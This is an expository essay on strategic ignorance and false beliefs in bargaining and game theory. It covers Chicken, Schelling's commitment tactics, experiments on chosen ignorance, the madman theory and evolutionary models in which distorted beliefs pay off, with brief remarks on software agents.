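# When ignorance and false beliefs help: strategic distortion of belief among people and AI agents

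## What a player can lose by knowing more

In game theory and the study of bargaining, strategic ignorance means lacking information when the lack leads others to treat the player better. For example, a last-minute threat is pointless against a negotiator whom nobody can reach. A more disputed idea is that a player can also gain from distorted beliefs, which depart from the evidence but which the player really acts on. A bargainer who is wrongly sure that the other side will give way may hold out longer than a realist would, and the other side may notice this and give way. The same questions arise for software agents that bargain with one another, particularly if one agent can inspect another's beliefs.

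Both ideas sit awkwardly with a well-established result about people who decide alone.

### Free information and the lone decision-maker

If nobody else reacts to a person's decision, looking at free evidence never lowers that person's expected payoff. They can ignore the evidence and act as they would have anyway, and they gain if some possible finding would lead them to a better choice. The statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

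The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets the proof out in a few lines. Let g(k, j) be the payoff of act j if the evidence turns out to be k, multiplied by the probability of k. A person who chooses without looking has to pick one act for every possible k, and gets the largest of the sums. A person who looks first picks the best act for each k separately, and gets the sum of the largest values:

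Σ over k of [max over j of g(k, j)] ≥ max over j of [Σ over k of g(k, j)]

The two sides differ only in the order of adding and choosing, and choosing late is never worse.

David Blackwell, also a statistician, asked which of two sources of evidence is better when one does not yet know what decision the evidence will serve. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) calls experiment X more informative than Y if, in every decision problem, a statistician using X can match any expected loss attainable with Y. In 1953, Blackwell proved this ordering equivalent to another one, as *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2014) recounts. Adding noise to a signal therefore never helps a lone decision-maker, whatever the payoffs.

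Skyrms points out that Good's proof assumes the person expects to update properly on the evidence and then choose the best act. It also assumes that looking leaves the facts unchanged. Skyrms illustrates how that assumption can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello makes sure a match is dry by lighting it. In a game, this is the most worrying assumption, because a player often most wants to know what the other player will do, and the other player may act differently because someone is going to look.

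### One game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers, A and B, head towards each other, and each can dare (drive on) or swerve. Each wants to dare while the other swerves, but if both dare, both get their worst outcome. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| **A dares** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

A player's best response is the action with the highest payoff, given what the player believes the others will do. Here the best response to a driver who will dare is to swerve, which gives a payoff of −1 rather than −10. The best response to a driver who will swerve is to dare, which gives 0 rather than −0.5.

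Suppose first that A is a machine that tosses a fair coin to decide. If B has to choose without seeing the result, swerving is the better option and yields −0.75 on average. If B can see the result, B swerves when the machine dares and dares when it swerves, for an average of −0.5. Seeing the result therefore raises B's average payoff by 0.25, which is consistent with Good's theorem. The next case replaces the machine with a person who thinks ahead.

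**B sees A's move before choosing.** A knows that B will look and then do whatever pays best. So A dares, B swerves, and B gets −1. A has made a commitment, a choice that the player cannot or will not revise later. A player's Stackelberg payoff, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, is the most the player can get by committing first to an action that the other sees and best-responds to. For either driver, that payoff is 0. A lone decision-maker can always ignore what it learns, but that option doesn't protect B. B could announce that it will ignore A's car, but once A has dared, B gets −10 by daring too and −1 by swerving. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) make the same point in *Value of information in noncooperative games* about a firm that watches a rival set its output first. They write that the follower "cannot credibly ignore" what it has seen.

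**B cannot see A's move, and A knows it.** The two now in effect choose at the same time, and the usual way to predict their choices is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. This game has three. In the first, A dares and B swerves, and B gets −1, as before. In the second, B dares and A swerves, and B gets 0. In the third, both randomise, which B is willing to do only if daring and swerving give it the same expected payoff. If A dares with probability p, B expects −10p from daring and −0.5 − 0.5p from swerving, and these are equal when p = 1/19. By symmetry, B also dares with probability 1/19. Each player then expects −10/19, or about −0.53, and the cars collide about once in 361 encounters.

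So blindness leaves B no worse off in any of the equilibria, and better off in two of them. But it doesn't guarantee an improvement, because which equilibrium the drivers play depends on what they expect of each other, which the payoffs don't determine. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) analyses a similar game between rival claimants to an asset and credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the insight that custom, history or a mutual friend's ruling can set those expectations. If everyone in town assumes that A's family never yields, B gains nothing by going blind.

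**B wrongly believes that A always swerves, and A knows this.** B again chooses without seeing A's move, and its belief makes daring its best response. A expects B to dare, so A would lose 10 by daring and 1 by swerving. A therefore swerves, and B gets 0. B doesn't need to be certain, because daring is its best response whenever its confidence that A will swerve is above 18/19.

B correctly forecasts that A will swerve but is wrong about why. B thinks A would swerve against anybody, whereas A swerves only because B is about to dare. B also benefits from being unable to see A's car. Otherwise, B would see A driving on and correct the belief in time to swerve, and A, knowing that, would dare. The belief helps a driver only if the other driver does not hold the same belief about them. Two drivers who are each sure that the other always swerves will both dare. Each expects 0, but their true payoff,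 meaning what they actually receive, is −10.

### Knowing, and being known to know

A B who can see differs from a B who cannot in both what B knows and what A thinks B knows. The table below separates these two effects in the same game by showing B's expected payoff in each case. A plays its part of the randomised equilibrium when it thinks B is blind and dares when it thinks B can see. A blind B plays its part of the randomised equilibrium whether or not A knows that B is blind.

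| | A thinks B cannot see | A thinks B can see |
|---|---|---|
| **B can see** | −0.05 | −1 |
| **B cannot see** | −0.53 | −1.47 |

Whatever A believes, B does better by seeing than by being blind. If A believes B is blind, a secret peek at A raises B's payoff from −0.53 to −0.05. B does worst when blind while A believes B can see, because A then dares every time and B occasionally dares too, so they crash. B's payoff falls because A's belief changes from thinking B is blind (the left column) to thinking B can see (the right column).

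In *The Positive Value of Information*, the game theorist Abraham Neyman (1991) pointed out that the textbook examples in which knowledge hurts a player compare the equilibria of two different games. If both situations are instead part of a single larger game, and one player gets more information while everyone else's stays the same, that player cannot be worse off in equilibrium. The harm in the textbook examples therefore comes from the other side's reaction. That harm is still real, since in many negotiations a party cannot acquire information without the other side finding out or at least suspecting.

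With some practice, people behave roughly as this reasoning predicts. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, had pairs of students in Copenhagen divide 100 points in each of 15 rounds, with new random pairs each round. Player A demanded a share, then player B did, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than 100. If B sees A's demand, B's best response is to take what is left, so in theory A should demand nearly everything. Before A moved, B could commit to not seeing the demand. When A learned of B's decision, B chose not to see the demand 70.7% of the time on average, rising from below 40% at the start to above 85% at the end. When A did not learn of it, the average was 18.2%.

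Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, gives B's average earnings in points per round:

| | A learns B's decision | A does not learn it |
|---|---|---|
| **B sees A's demand** | 31.2 | 33.7 |
| **B does not see it** | 46.3 | 21.4 |

Bs who stayed blind earned more than informed Bs when A could see whether they had looked, and less when A could not. This comparison calls for some caution because the players chose for themselves whether to look, and those who looked in the visible condition did so mostly in the early rounds, when everyone was still learning. Information also hurt B far less than theory predicts. Informed Bs earned nearly a third of the points instead of almost none, partly because A asked for only 63.3 on average. B's visible blindness did not lower A's earnings, a result the Chicken example would not suggest. A earned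 46.1 against a blind B and 45.9 against an informed one, because informed Bs often responded to a greedy demand by blocking the deal. The players reached agreement in 93% of rounds with a visibly blind B and in 76% with a visibly informed one.

Poulsen attributes the slow start to people's habit, formed outside the laboratory, of assuming that information is good. The assumption is sensible, but it would be useful to know how often it misleads them.

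The oldest example of knowledge hurting a player is the pair of competing firms that Bertschinger and colleagues discuss. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output, and production costs nothing. If the firms choose output simultaneously, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm sees the other's output first, the leader produces 6 and the follower's best response is to produce 3. The leader then earns 18 and the follower earns 9, which is 7 less than the follower would have earned without the extra knowledge.

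A player cannot lose by knowing more in a game of pure conflict, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Each player in such a game can guarantee itself a certain payoff whatever the other does, and information only adds to the ways of guaranteeing it. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) describes another class of games, in which every player benefits from more information. Chicken belongs to neither group, because its players disagree about who should yield but agree that they do not want to crash.

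Bertschinger and colleagues also prove that in practically every game, some small change to what a player can observe gives that player more information and a lower payoff. This result is weaker than it sounds because they measure information by a single number, such as the number of bits a signal carries. On that measure, even a lone decision-maker can lose by swapping a few useful bits for a larger number of useless ones. Their simulations are more informative. When a follower sees the leader's move through a noisy channel, slightly less noise sometimes helps the follower and sometimes hurts it, depending on how noisy the channel already was. There is still no general account of these effects. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026), which works out how much a single decision-maker can gain from better information, names extending this to several players as perhaps the most important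 open question.

### Ignorance, error and taste

Discussions of the advantage of "not knowing" often fail to distinguish four conditions B might be in. The first is lacking information, which is a fact about B alone and never helps by itself. The second is being known to lack information, which also depends on what A knows and can make A more accommodating. Neither condition involves a false belief. For example, the blind driver in the randomised equilibrium correctly thinks A will dare one time in 19.

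Holding a false belief is different, because B's estimate is wrong and B would act otherwise if the estimate were right. Having unusual preferences is different again, because B need not be wrong about anything. If B really would rather crash than be seen to yield, it dares whatever A does. If A knows this, A swerves and B gets 0.

The overconfident driver and the proud one look the same from the outside, but they respond differently to evidence. If both learn, in time to react, that A's steering wheel is locked and that A is going to dare, the overconfident driver swerves, provided it still responds to evidence, while the proud one drives on. The blind driver never receives the news. An advantage that rests on a false belief therefore lasts only as long as something prevents its correction, and a rival who would benefit from correcting the belief has an incentive to do so.

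The arithmetic above shows that a false belief can benefit its holder, but theorists disagree about whether it is ever the best way to get that benefit. A driver with accurate beliefs who can visibly bind itself to dare also gets 0, and it can first check whether the other driver has already done the same, which the deluded driver sees no reason to do. Some theorists go further and argue that a suitably designed agent needs neither delusion nor blindness. They point to an updateless agent, which follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything and so could look at A's car and still dare. Those who think false beliefs have a real place in strategy have to show where these alternatives are unavailable, too demanding or not believed.

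## Schelling's view: being uninformed, unreachable or unreasonable can strengthen a bargainer

The best-known argument that a handicap can help a bargainer comes from Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*. Schelling studied bargains where more for one side means less for the other, as when two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for only one. Both drivers would prefer many outcomes to staying where they are. But at any of those outcomes, at least one driver would have been willing to concede more, and the other knows it. Each side concedes only if it expects the other not to, so strength and intelligence don't determine which driver backs up.

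Schelling looked for the answer in tactics, especially those that involve "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". If two trucks meet where neither can pass and one has no reverse gear, the other driver can only back up or sit there. A bargainer's power to constrain an opponent may therefore depend on the ability to bind oneself. Besides deliberate promises, Schelling's examples include people who are out of reach, badly informed, weak or apparently out of their minds.

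### Handicaps that pay

A man threatens to stab himself on a householder's porch unless he is given $10. Schelling thinks he is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A calm man's threat is hard to believe, because he would lose far more than $10 by carrying it out. Bloodshot eyes are evidence that this man might do it anyway. The householder can't tell from them whether he underestimates the injury, doesn't care about it, or is too agitated to think. Any of these would help him equally, as long as the householder sees signs of it.

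Other handicaps make a bargainer hard to threaten. A threat of mutual destruction cannot deter an adversary who is too unintelligent to understand it or too weak to control the people he represents. A government that cannot collect its own taxes may receive aid that donors would refuse to a more capable one. Union leaders sometimes create such a weakness on purpose. Before wage talks, they persuade their members that the employer can afford $2 and that any negotiator who gets much less is incompetent. Management then faces a strike that the leaders can no longer call off. The tactic works even if the leaders do not believe these claims, as long as the members do.

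Schelling begins his discussion of ignorance with an imaginary culture in which saying "cross my heart" makes an offer final. When two people bargain face to face, whoever says it first wins, because the other can only take what is left or get nothing. If they bargain by letter instead, the words bind the writer on signing, but the other person doesn't see them until the letter arrives. Both may therefore sign before either letter arrives, and if their demands are incompatible, neither can retreat and there is no sale. Each has to consider whether the other has already signed.

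Suppose next that one of them cannot receive letters, and that the other knows this. The unreachable party has an advantage, because no letter can deter them from signing. The other party can avoid a stalemate only by not signing. Schelling adds that a person who doesn't recognise the other side's ceremonies of commitment may benefit in the same way, "if the ignorance is fully appreciated".

In one variation, only members of a cult treat "cross my heart" as binding, and everyone knows who belongs. Members can then make final offers, while everyone else can only haggle. Schelling allows that people may merely believe the words are binding. In that case, members could be wrong about what would happen if they broke their word, and would benefit from the error.

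Another passage describes a case closer to the overconfident driver in Chicken. A seller knows that a buyer would pay up to 20 for something, but the buyer resolves not to go above 16 because the buyer is convinced that the seller will give way, and the seller does. The buyer's belief came true because the buyer acted on it, and Schelling thought that "bluffing" and "fooling" did not adequately describe this. But he did not argue that a buyer needs such a conviction. Much more of the essay is about ways of changing the buyer's real incentives, for example by a bet that makes paying more ruinous.

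These advantages all depend on the other side seeing the handicap and understanding its consequences. Otherwise the bargainer gives up flexibility without gaining anything. Schelling therefore expected disputes over how public the talks should be. A union that stakes its reputation on a demand needs outsiders to know both the demand and the final settlement, so an employer with no similar audience may insist on secret talks.

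Both sides can often use the same tactics. If two unreachable bargainers are dividing 100 and each has committed to taking 60, both get nothing. A single committed bargainer can also cause a breakdown by demanding more than the other side is able to concede. Schelling's argument therefore shows how a handicap can help one party in the right circumstances, but it includes no estimate of how often those circumstances arise.

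### How much should a buyer know?

Schelling argued mostly by example. Game theory in the 1950s tended to leave out who knows what and when. Myerson credits Schelling with showing John Harsanyi, Reinhard Selten and other theorists why they needed models that included it. Economists could use such models to ask how much ignorance is worth and how much of it is best.

Kessler (1998), in *The Value of Ignorance*, considered an agent who can gather private information before signing a contract, such as a builder who can survey a site before agreeing to terms. The other party writes the contract based on how likely the agent is to be informed. If the unknown fact can take only two values, the agent benefits when there is some chance that it stayed ignorant. Kessler concludes that the agent is never perfectly informed in equilibrium, even when the last piece of information is free.

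*Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing* (Roesler and Szentes, 2017) gives a clear numerical example. A seller names a price for an object, and a buyer accepts or refuses. The object's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The seller knows how much the buyer has been able to learn about that value, but not what the buyer found out.

If the buyer learns nothing, their best estimate of the value is 0.5, so the seller charges 0.5 and takes the whole gain from the trade. If the buyer learns the value exactly, a price of p produces a sale with probability 1 − p, so the seller maximises p(1 − p) and again charges 0.5. The buyer then buys only when the object is worth more than 0.5, and gains 0.125 on average.

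The buyer does best with partial information, and Roesler and Szentes look for the kind that leads to the lowest price. It spreads out the buyer's estimates so that the chance of a sale at price p is about 0.2/p, for any p from about 0.2 to 0.87. Doubling the price then halves the chance of a sale, so the seller earns 0.2 on average at every price in that range and has no reason to prefer a high one. In the outcome that is best for the buyer, the seller charges 0.2 and the buyer always buys. The buyer's average payoff is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, more than twice what full knowledge would bring. The price can't go lower because the buyer's estimates would have to be more spread out than any information about the object could make them.

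The buyer always buys, so the information is useless for that decision. About one time in five, the object turns out to be worth less than the buyer paid. But the buyer's estimates are unbiased, so the advantage comes entirely from a gap in knowledge rather than from a false belief.

The buyer's benefit from partial information also depends on whether the seller can see how much the buyer has learned. *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) changes only that assumption, so the seller has to guess. A buyer who could count on a price of 0.2 would want to know only whether the object is worth more than 0.2, which the ideal partial information leaves unclear. The buyer would therefore be tempted to look more closely, and the low price could not last.

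When learning is free but hidden, the model has several equilibria. In the one that is best for both sides, the buyer learns everything. In the worst, the buyer has the same partial information that was ideal before, but the price is about 0.715. At that price the buyer has no reason to learn more, because the information already reveals whether the object is worth more than the price. The table compares the four outcomes.

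| What the buyer learns | Price | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Everything | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| The ideal part, and the seller can see this | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| The same part, but the seller cannot see this | 0.715 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The last row matters because buyers do not pay even a small cost for information that the expected prices make useless to them. Ravid and colleagues prove that as the cost of learning shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the worst equilibrium, not the one with full knowledge. They conclude that having information can be much better than having cheap access to it. This may mean that experienced traders, who already know the market, get better terms than novices who could easily look things up.

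The same ignorance is therefore worth 0.30 to the buyer in one setting and 0.04 in the other, which supports Schelling's insistence that ignorance be visible. In practice, buyers will find it hard to prove that they haven't looked, particularly when looking is easy and private.

### Choosing ignorance in the laboratory

In the Copenhagen experiment by Poulsen and Roos, most players learned not to look at an opponent's demand when the opponent would know whether they had looked. When player B doesn't look, player A loses the advantage of moving first, but any two demands that add up to 100 form an equilibrium, including 99 for A and 1 for B. The theory therefore does not by itself explain why B gained from not looking. Poulsen and Roos assumed that people would settle on an even split, and a shared idea of fairness led most players to do so. In the rounds where B didn't look, A demanded exactly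 50 about 90% of the time, and B did so 88% of the time.

B players learned largely from results, and the more they had earned by staying blind, the more likely they were to do it again. People may learn this less readily in more complicated settings. Poulsen and Roos cite an experiment with competing firms in which many subjects waited to see their rival's output, although moving early was always better, and only slowly stopped waiting.

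Conrads and Irlenbusch (2013), in *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining*, tested a different kind of ignorance, about how an offer affects the other person. In Cologne, 592 participants played a single round in pairs. The proposer offered option A or B, and if the responder refused, both got nothing. The payoffs depended on which of two equally likely situations applied. The table shows them in euros, with the proposer's first.

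| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| **Interests conflict** | 6, 1 | 4, 5 |
| **Interests agree** | 6, 5 | 4, 1 |

The proposer always preferred option A. The responder always knew which situation they were in, and the experimenters varied what the proposer knew and how the proposer had learned it. The next table shows how many responders were willing to accept option A when interests conflicted and it paid them 1 euro and the proposer 6.

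| What the responder knew about the proposer | Willing to accept A |
|---|---|
| The experimenters had informed the proposer | 11 of 16 |
| The experimenters had kept the proposer ignorant | 15 of 16 |
| The proposer had chosen to look | 14 of 35 |
| The proposer had chosen not to look | 7 of 12 |
| The proposer had chosen to look, where looking might fail | 8 of 20 |
| The proposer was ignorant, by choice or because looking had failed | 21 of 31 |

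Ignorance clearly helped proposers when the experimenters imposed it. Uninformed proposers earned 5.69 euros on average, against 5.19 for informed ones. When proposers could choose whether to look, 24% chose not to, but the benefit was doubtful. In *On Fraud, Ignorance, and Lying*, Conrads (2014) estimates from the responders' decisions that a proposer who openly refused to look could expect 4.74 euros, while one who looked and then made the more profitable offer could expect 5.

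The result reversed when attempts to look failed half the time, so that responders could not tell whether ignorance was deliberate. Again, 24% of proposers chose not to look. Ignorant proposers earned 5.20 euros on average, against 4.83 for informed ones, but that gap looks fragile. Expected payoffs were 5.04 against 4.85 euros, and most of the difference comes from a single responder who turned down an offer that would have paid 5 euros.

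These proposers seem to have stayed ignorant to influence the responder, not to spare their own consciences. When responders could not find out whether the proposer had looked, only 4 of 32 proposers chose not to look. But the mechanism differs from the one in Schelling's letters. A responder who cared only about money would accept 1 euro from anybody, so the proposer's ignorance does not shift the burden of avoiding a stalemate. It works as an excuse, because people more readily forgive a bad offer from someone who may not have known it was bad. That would explain why the excuse worked best when responders could not be sure that the ignorance was deliberate.

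Earlier experiments, in which players had no choice about what they knew, suggest that ignorance may help or hurt a bargainer, depending on what they don't know. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, an earlier version of the same study, describe 1960 work by Siegel and Fouraker in which sellers who knew only their own profits tended to do better than buyers who knew both sides' profits, though the difference was not statistically significant. Siegel and Fouraker thought the sellers aimed higher and conceded less because they could not form realistic expectations. In a 1982 experiment by Roth and Murnighan, informed negotiators exploited opponents who did not know how much money there was to divide.

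### Making oneself irrational

Informed players in Copenhagen had some protection because many were willing to block greedy demands. In the version of the game where B always saw A's demand, 70% of B players who faced a demand for 80 asked for more than the remaining 20, which left both players with nothing. Giving up the 20 is unreasonable for someone who only wants money, but it made greedy demands risky.

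In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes a much more extreme case, called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens a safe full of gold. If the man refuses, the robber may kill one child to show that he is serious. But if the man gives in, the robber may still kill the whole family, because they could describe the getaway car to the police. The man happens to have a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks it before the robber can stop him. Soon he is reeling, saying that he loves his children and asking the robber to kill them. Threats and torture no longer affect what he does. The robber can only flee, and he has less reason to kill the man, who now seems unlikely to write down the car's number plate.

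The drug breaks the link between what the man wants and what he does, and a threat works only through that link. It does not give him a false belief about the robber. If the man had been convinced that the gun was a toy, he would also have ignored the threat, but the robber could have corrected him by firing it. Evidence could not reverse the drug's effects in this way. The drawback is that the man may harm himself or his children before the police arrive, a risk that Parfit considers small because the man has no gun.

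Parfit used the case to argue that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. The man is right to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. The philosopher David Gauthier held instead that acting from a disposition is rational if having the disposition is in one's interest. If Gauthier is right, somebody could rationally ignore threats without taking the drug, because being a person who ignores threats is in their interest. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality*, replied that a disposition that was worth acquiring may later become plainly self-destructive. For example, somebody who ignores threats may meet a person who is certain to carry one out. Parfit thought that continuing to ignore the threat would then be irrational, however good the reasons for acquiring the disposition had been.

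### The madman theory

Parfit's victim uses madness to defeat a threat. The "madman theory" in international politics holds that a leader can also use madness to make a threat more believable. Daniel Ellsberg, a strategist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, discussed the idea in a 1959 lecture called "The Political Uses of Madness". A threat to start a nuclear war is easier to believe from a leader who might not care about the consequences than from one who understands them.

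The phrase "madman theory" comes from Richard Nixon, according to the memoirs of his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe that he might do anything to end the war, including using nuclear weapons. In October 1969, his administration secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces in ways that it expected the Soviet Union to detect. No breakthrough followed, and American forces stayed in Vietnam until 1973. Because Nixon was feigning, the episode is a poor test of what real madness would have achieved, but it does show how hard it is to convey madness through signals that a calculating government could also send.

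For a madman's threat to work, the opponent must believe that the leader will carry it out if refused and hold back if obeyed. Evidence of madness makes the threat more believable but the promise to hold back less so, a problem that Schelling's unreachable letter-writer does not have. The man on the porch does have it, since there is no point in paying $10 to somebody who looks likely to stab himself anyway.

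Recent research gives the theory limited support. In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), the political scientist Roseanne McManus compared the records of leaders with and without reputations for madness. She found that such a reputation made leaders worse at deterring challenges. Once a crisis had begun, it sometimes hurt them too, though under some conditions it may have helped. These comparisons can't fully separate the effect of the reputation from the effect of the behaviour that earned it.

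Survey experiments avoid that problem, but they ask about imaginary crises. In *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023), Joshua Schwartz, also a political scientist, found that seeming mad gave a leader a limited advantage over foreign opponents but significantly hurt the leader's standing with their own public. That damage at home can also weaken the strategy abroad, because a foreign government that expects voters or officials to restrain the leader has less reason to give in.

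## The view that selection favours false beliefs

Schelling's examples suggest that a false belief can benefit the person who holds it, but they don't explain why people would come to hold such beliefs or why they wouldn't soon correct them. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) argues that competition may favour firms that make errors if their rivals react to those errors. The paper uses the same kind of reasoning as an older argument that reached nearly the opposite conclusion, which it traces to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman in the early 1950s. In the older argument, firms that misjudge their market earn less than firms that judge it correctly, so competition removes them, whether or not anyone deliberately maximises profit.

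### Dispositions, choices and true payoffs

The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed the method behind this conclusion, the indirect evolutionary approach, in 1992. In *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, Huck and Oechssler (1998) explain how it differs from ordinary evolutionary game theory. In an ordinary model, animals or people inherit an action and carry it out. In the indirect approach, they inherit a disposition, such as a taste for revenge or an inflated idea of their own prospects, and choose whatever seems best to them. They can therefore treat different opponents differently, and opponents can adapt to them.

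Such a model has a fast process and a slow one. In the fast process, dispositions stay fixed while players meet in pairs. Each player best-responds according to its own preferences and beliefs, and their choices settle into an equilibrium of the game as they see it. The modeller then calculates each player's true payoff, which excludes imaginary profits and private satisfactions. In the slow process, dispositions that bring higher true payoffs become more common. Parents may pass them on to children, or people may imitate whoever is doing well. The same mathematics applies in either case, and would also apply to the training of AI systems if training favoured dispositions with higher true payoffs.

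*From Teleology to Evolution*, by Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt, illustrates the method with a game of trust. Ann can refuse to deal with Bob, which gives her 0.4 and him nothing, or she can trust him. If she trusts him, he can reward her, so that she gets 1 and he gets 0.6, or he can exploit her, so that she gets nothing and he gets 1. If Bob cares only about these payoffs, he would exploit her. If Ann knows this, she refuses to deal and he gets nothing. But if exploiting her would trouble Bob's conscience by more than the extra 0.4 is worth to him, he would reward her. If Ann can see that, she trusts him and he gets 0.6. Only the payoffs count towards Bob's success, so he does better with a conscience, and consciences spread.

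Bob's conscience is a preference, and he has no false beliefs. The same method also applies to errors, and the two competing firms from the beginning of this discussion are an example.

### What an error costs and what it gains

As before, the price is 12 minus total output, production costs nothing, and two firms with accurate beliefs each produce 4 and earn 16. Suppose firm 1 believes the intercept (the price at which nobody would buy anything) is 15. Firm 2 knows the intercept is 12 and knows what firm 1 believes.

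If firm 2 produces y, firm 1 expects to earn x(15 − x − y) from producing x, so its best response is (15 − y)/2. Firm 2's best response is (12 − x)/2. Both conditions hold when firm 1 produces 6 and firm 2 produces 3. The price is then 3, and the firms earn 18 and 9. Firm 1's error therefore leads to the same payoffs as if it had moved first, as in the Stackelberg model.

The error affects firm 1's profit in two ways. If firm 2 had kept its output at 4, firm 1's increase in output from 4 to 6 would have lowered the price to 2 and firm 1's profit from 16 to 12. But firm 2 cuts its output by 1, which raises the price by 1 and adds 6 to firm 1's profit on its 6 units. The table shows the same calculation for other errors.

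| Firm 1's error about the intercept | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Cost of overproducing | Gain from firm 2's cut | Firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.03 | 4.02 | 3.99 | 0.0004 | 0.0402 | 16.04 |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 16.38 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

When the error shrinks from 0.3 to 0.03, the gain becomes about ten times smaller but the cost becomes a hundred times smaller, because the gain is first-order and the cost is second-order. An accurate firm already produces the amount that maximises its profit, so a slight change in its own output hardly affects that profit. A slight change in its rival's output matters more, because the rival is not producing the amount that would be best for the firm. At an error of 6, the cost cancels the gain, and larger errors lose money.

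Heifetz and colleagues prove that this pattern is very general. The rate at which a player's true payoff changes, as a distortion first appears, is the sum of two products:

(effect of own action on own payoff) × (change in own action) + (effect of the other's action on own payoff) × (change in the other's action)

The first product is zero, because in equilibrium an accurate player's action is already the best response. The second is zero only by coincidence. In the example, each extra unit from firm 2 reduces firm 1's profit by 4, and each unit of error makes firm 2 cut output by a third of a unit, so firm 1's profit initially rises by 4/3 per unit of error. Heifetz and colleagues conclude that in "almost every game", and for almost every kind of distortion, some amount of it benefits the player. "Almost every" here means that the exceptions are so rare that a random small change to the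 payoffs would practically always remove them.

The theorem is weaker than it may sound. It doesn't predict whether players will benefit from overestimating or underestimating something. It implies that a population will not become entirely accurate, but accurate players may still remain. It also requires opponents to react to the distortion. If they can never detect it, selection generally favours accuracy. The theorem applies to games in which players can adjust their actions by small amounts, unlike Chicken, where a driver can only dare or swerve and a slightly overconfident one still swerves.

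The theorem covers distortions of any kind, not only false beliefs. A firm that knows the intercept is 12, but whose owner enjoys being big and values each unit produced at 3 more than it brings in, would also produce 6 and earn 18. The argument gives good reason to expect something other than accurate profit-seeking, but no reason to expect false beliefs rather than unusual tastes or a contract that rewards a manager for output.

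### When both firms can be wrong

Firm 1's success depended partly on firm 2's accuracy. If firm 1 overestimates the intercept by s and firm 2 by t, firm 1 produces (12 + 2s − t)/3 and the price is (12 − s − t)/3. Multiplying these gives firm 1's true profit, which is highest when s = (12 − t)/4. Firm 1's best error is therefore 3 if firm 2 is accurate, but 2.25 if firm 2's error is 3. The two errors are best responses to each other when both are 2.4. Each firm then believes the intercept is 14.4 and produces 4.8, the price is 2.4, and each earns 11.52.

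The table shows what a firm earns with and without this error.

| | Rival is accurate | Rival's error is 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is accurate** | 16 | 10.24 |
| **Firm's error is 2.4** | 17.92 | 11.52 |

The mistaken firm earns more than an accurate one would in its place, whatever its rival believes. Selection can therefore favour the mistake at every step, even though two mistaken firms earn less than two accurate ones.

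*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) shows that populations converge on this stable state from any starting mix that includes the whole range of errors, which stability alone does not guarantee. Suppose that firms' errors range from −4 to 4. The best error is then between 2 and 4, depending on the rival. Any firm with an error below 2, including an accurate firm, earns less than a firm with an error of exactly 2 would earn against the same rival. As firms with errors below 2 disappear, the best error narrows to between 2 and 2.5, so firms with larger errors disappear too. The range then narrows to between 2.375 and 2.5, and eventually closes in on 2.4. The published proof assumes that the two firms' products are slightly different, and identical products are the limiting case.

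Errors can also leave both sides better off. Heifetz and colleagues' formula covers partners whose efforts raise the return on each other's work. Suppose a partner who puts in x receives x(12 + y/2 − x) when the other puts in y. Partners with accurate beliefs each put in 8 and receive 64. The stable error is to overestimate the 12 by about 1.1, which leads each to put in about 8.7 and receive about 66.6. Both gain because one partner's optimism makes that partner work harder, and the other responds by working harder too.

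Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, found a similar advantage in financial markets. Their model has two traders with imperfect private information about an asset's value. An overconfident trader, who overrates the accuracy of that information, trades more aggressively, and a rational rival responds by trading less. The overconfident trader can then earn more than the rival and more than it would have earned if it were rational. For some parameter values, two investment funds face a prisoner's dilemma in which both hire overconfident managers. Heifetz and colleagues point to some evidence that experienced traders are more overconfident than newcomers, which is consistent with selection. But the experienced traders may also have grown confident because they were lucky, while unlucky traders left the market.

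### Misjudging the other player

The firms so far have been wrong about the market, whereas the deluded driver in Chicken was wrong about the other driver. Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, study errors about the opponent. They give each player a rule that turns what the opponent really does into what the player thinks the opponent does. For an accurate player, the two are the same. A biased firm might think that its rival produces half of what it really produces, or that the rival always produces 4 units.

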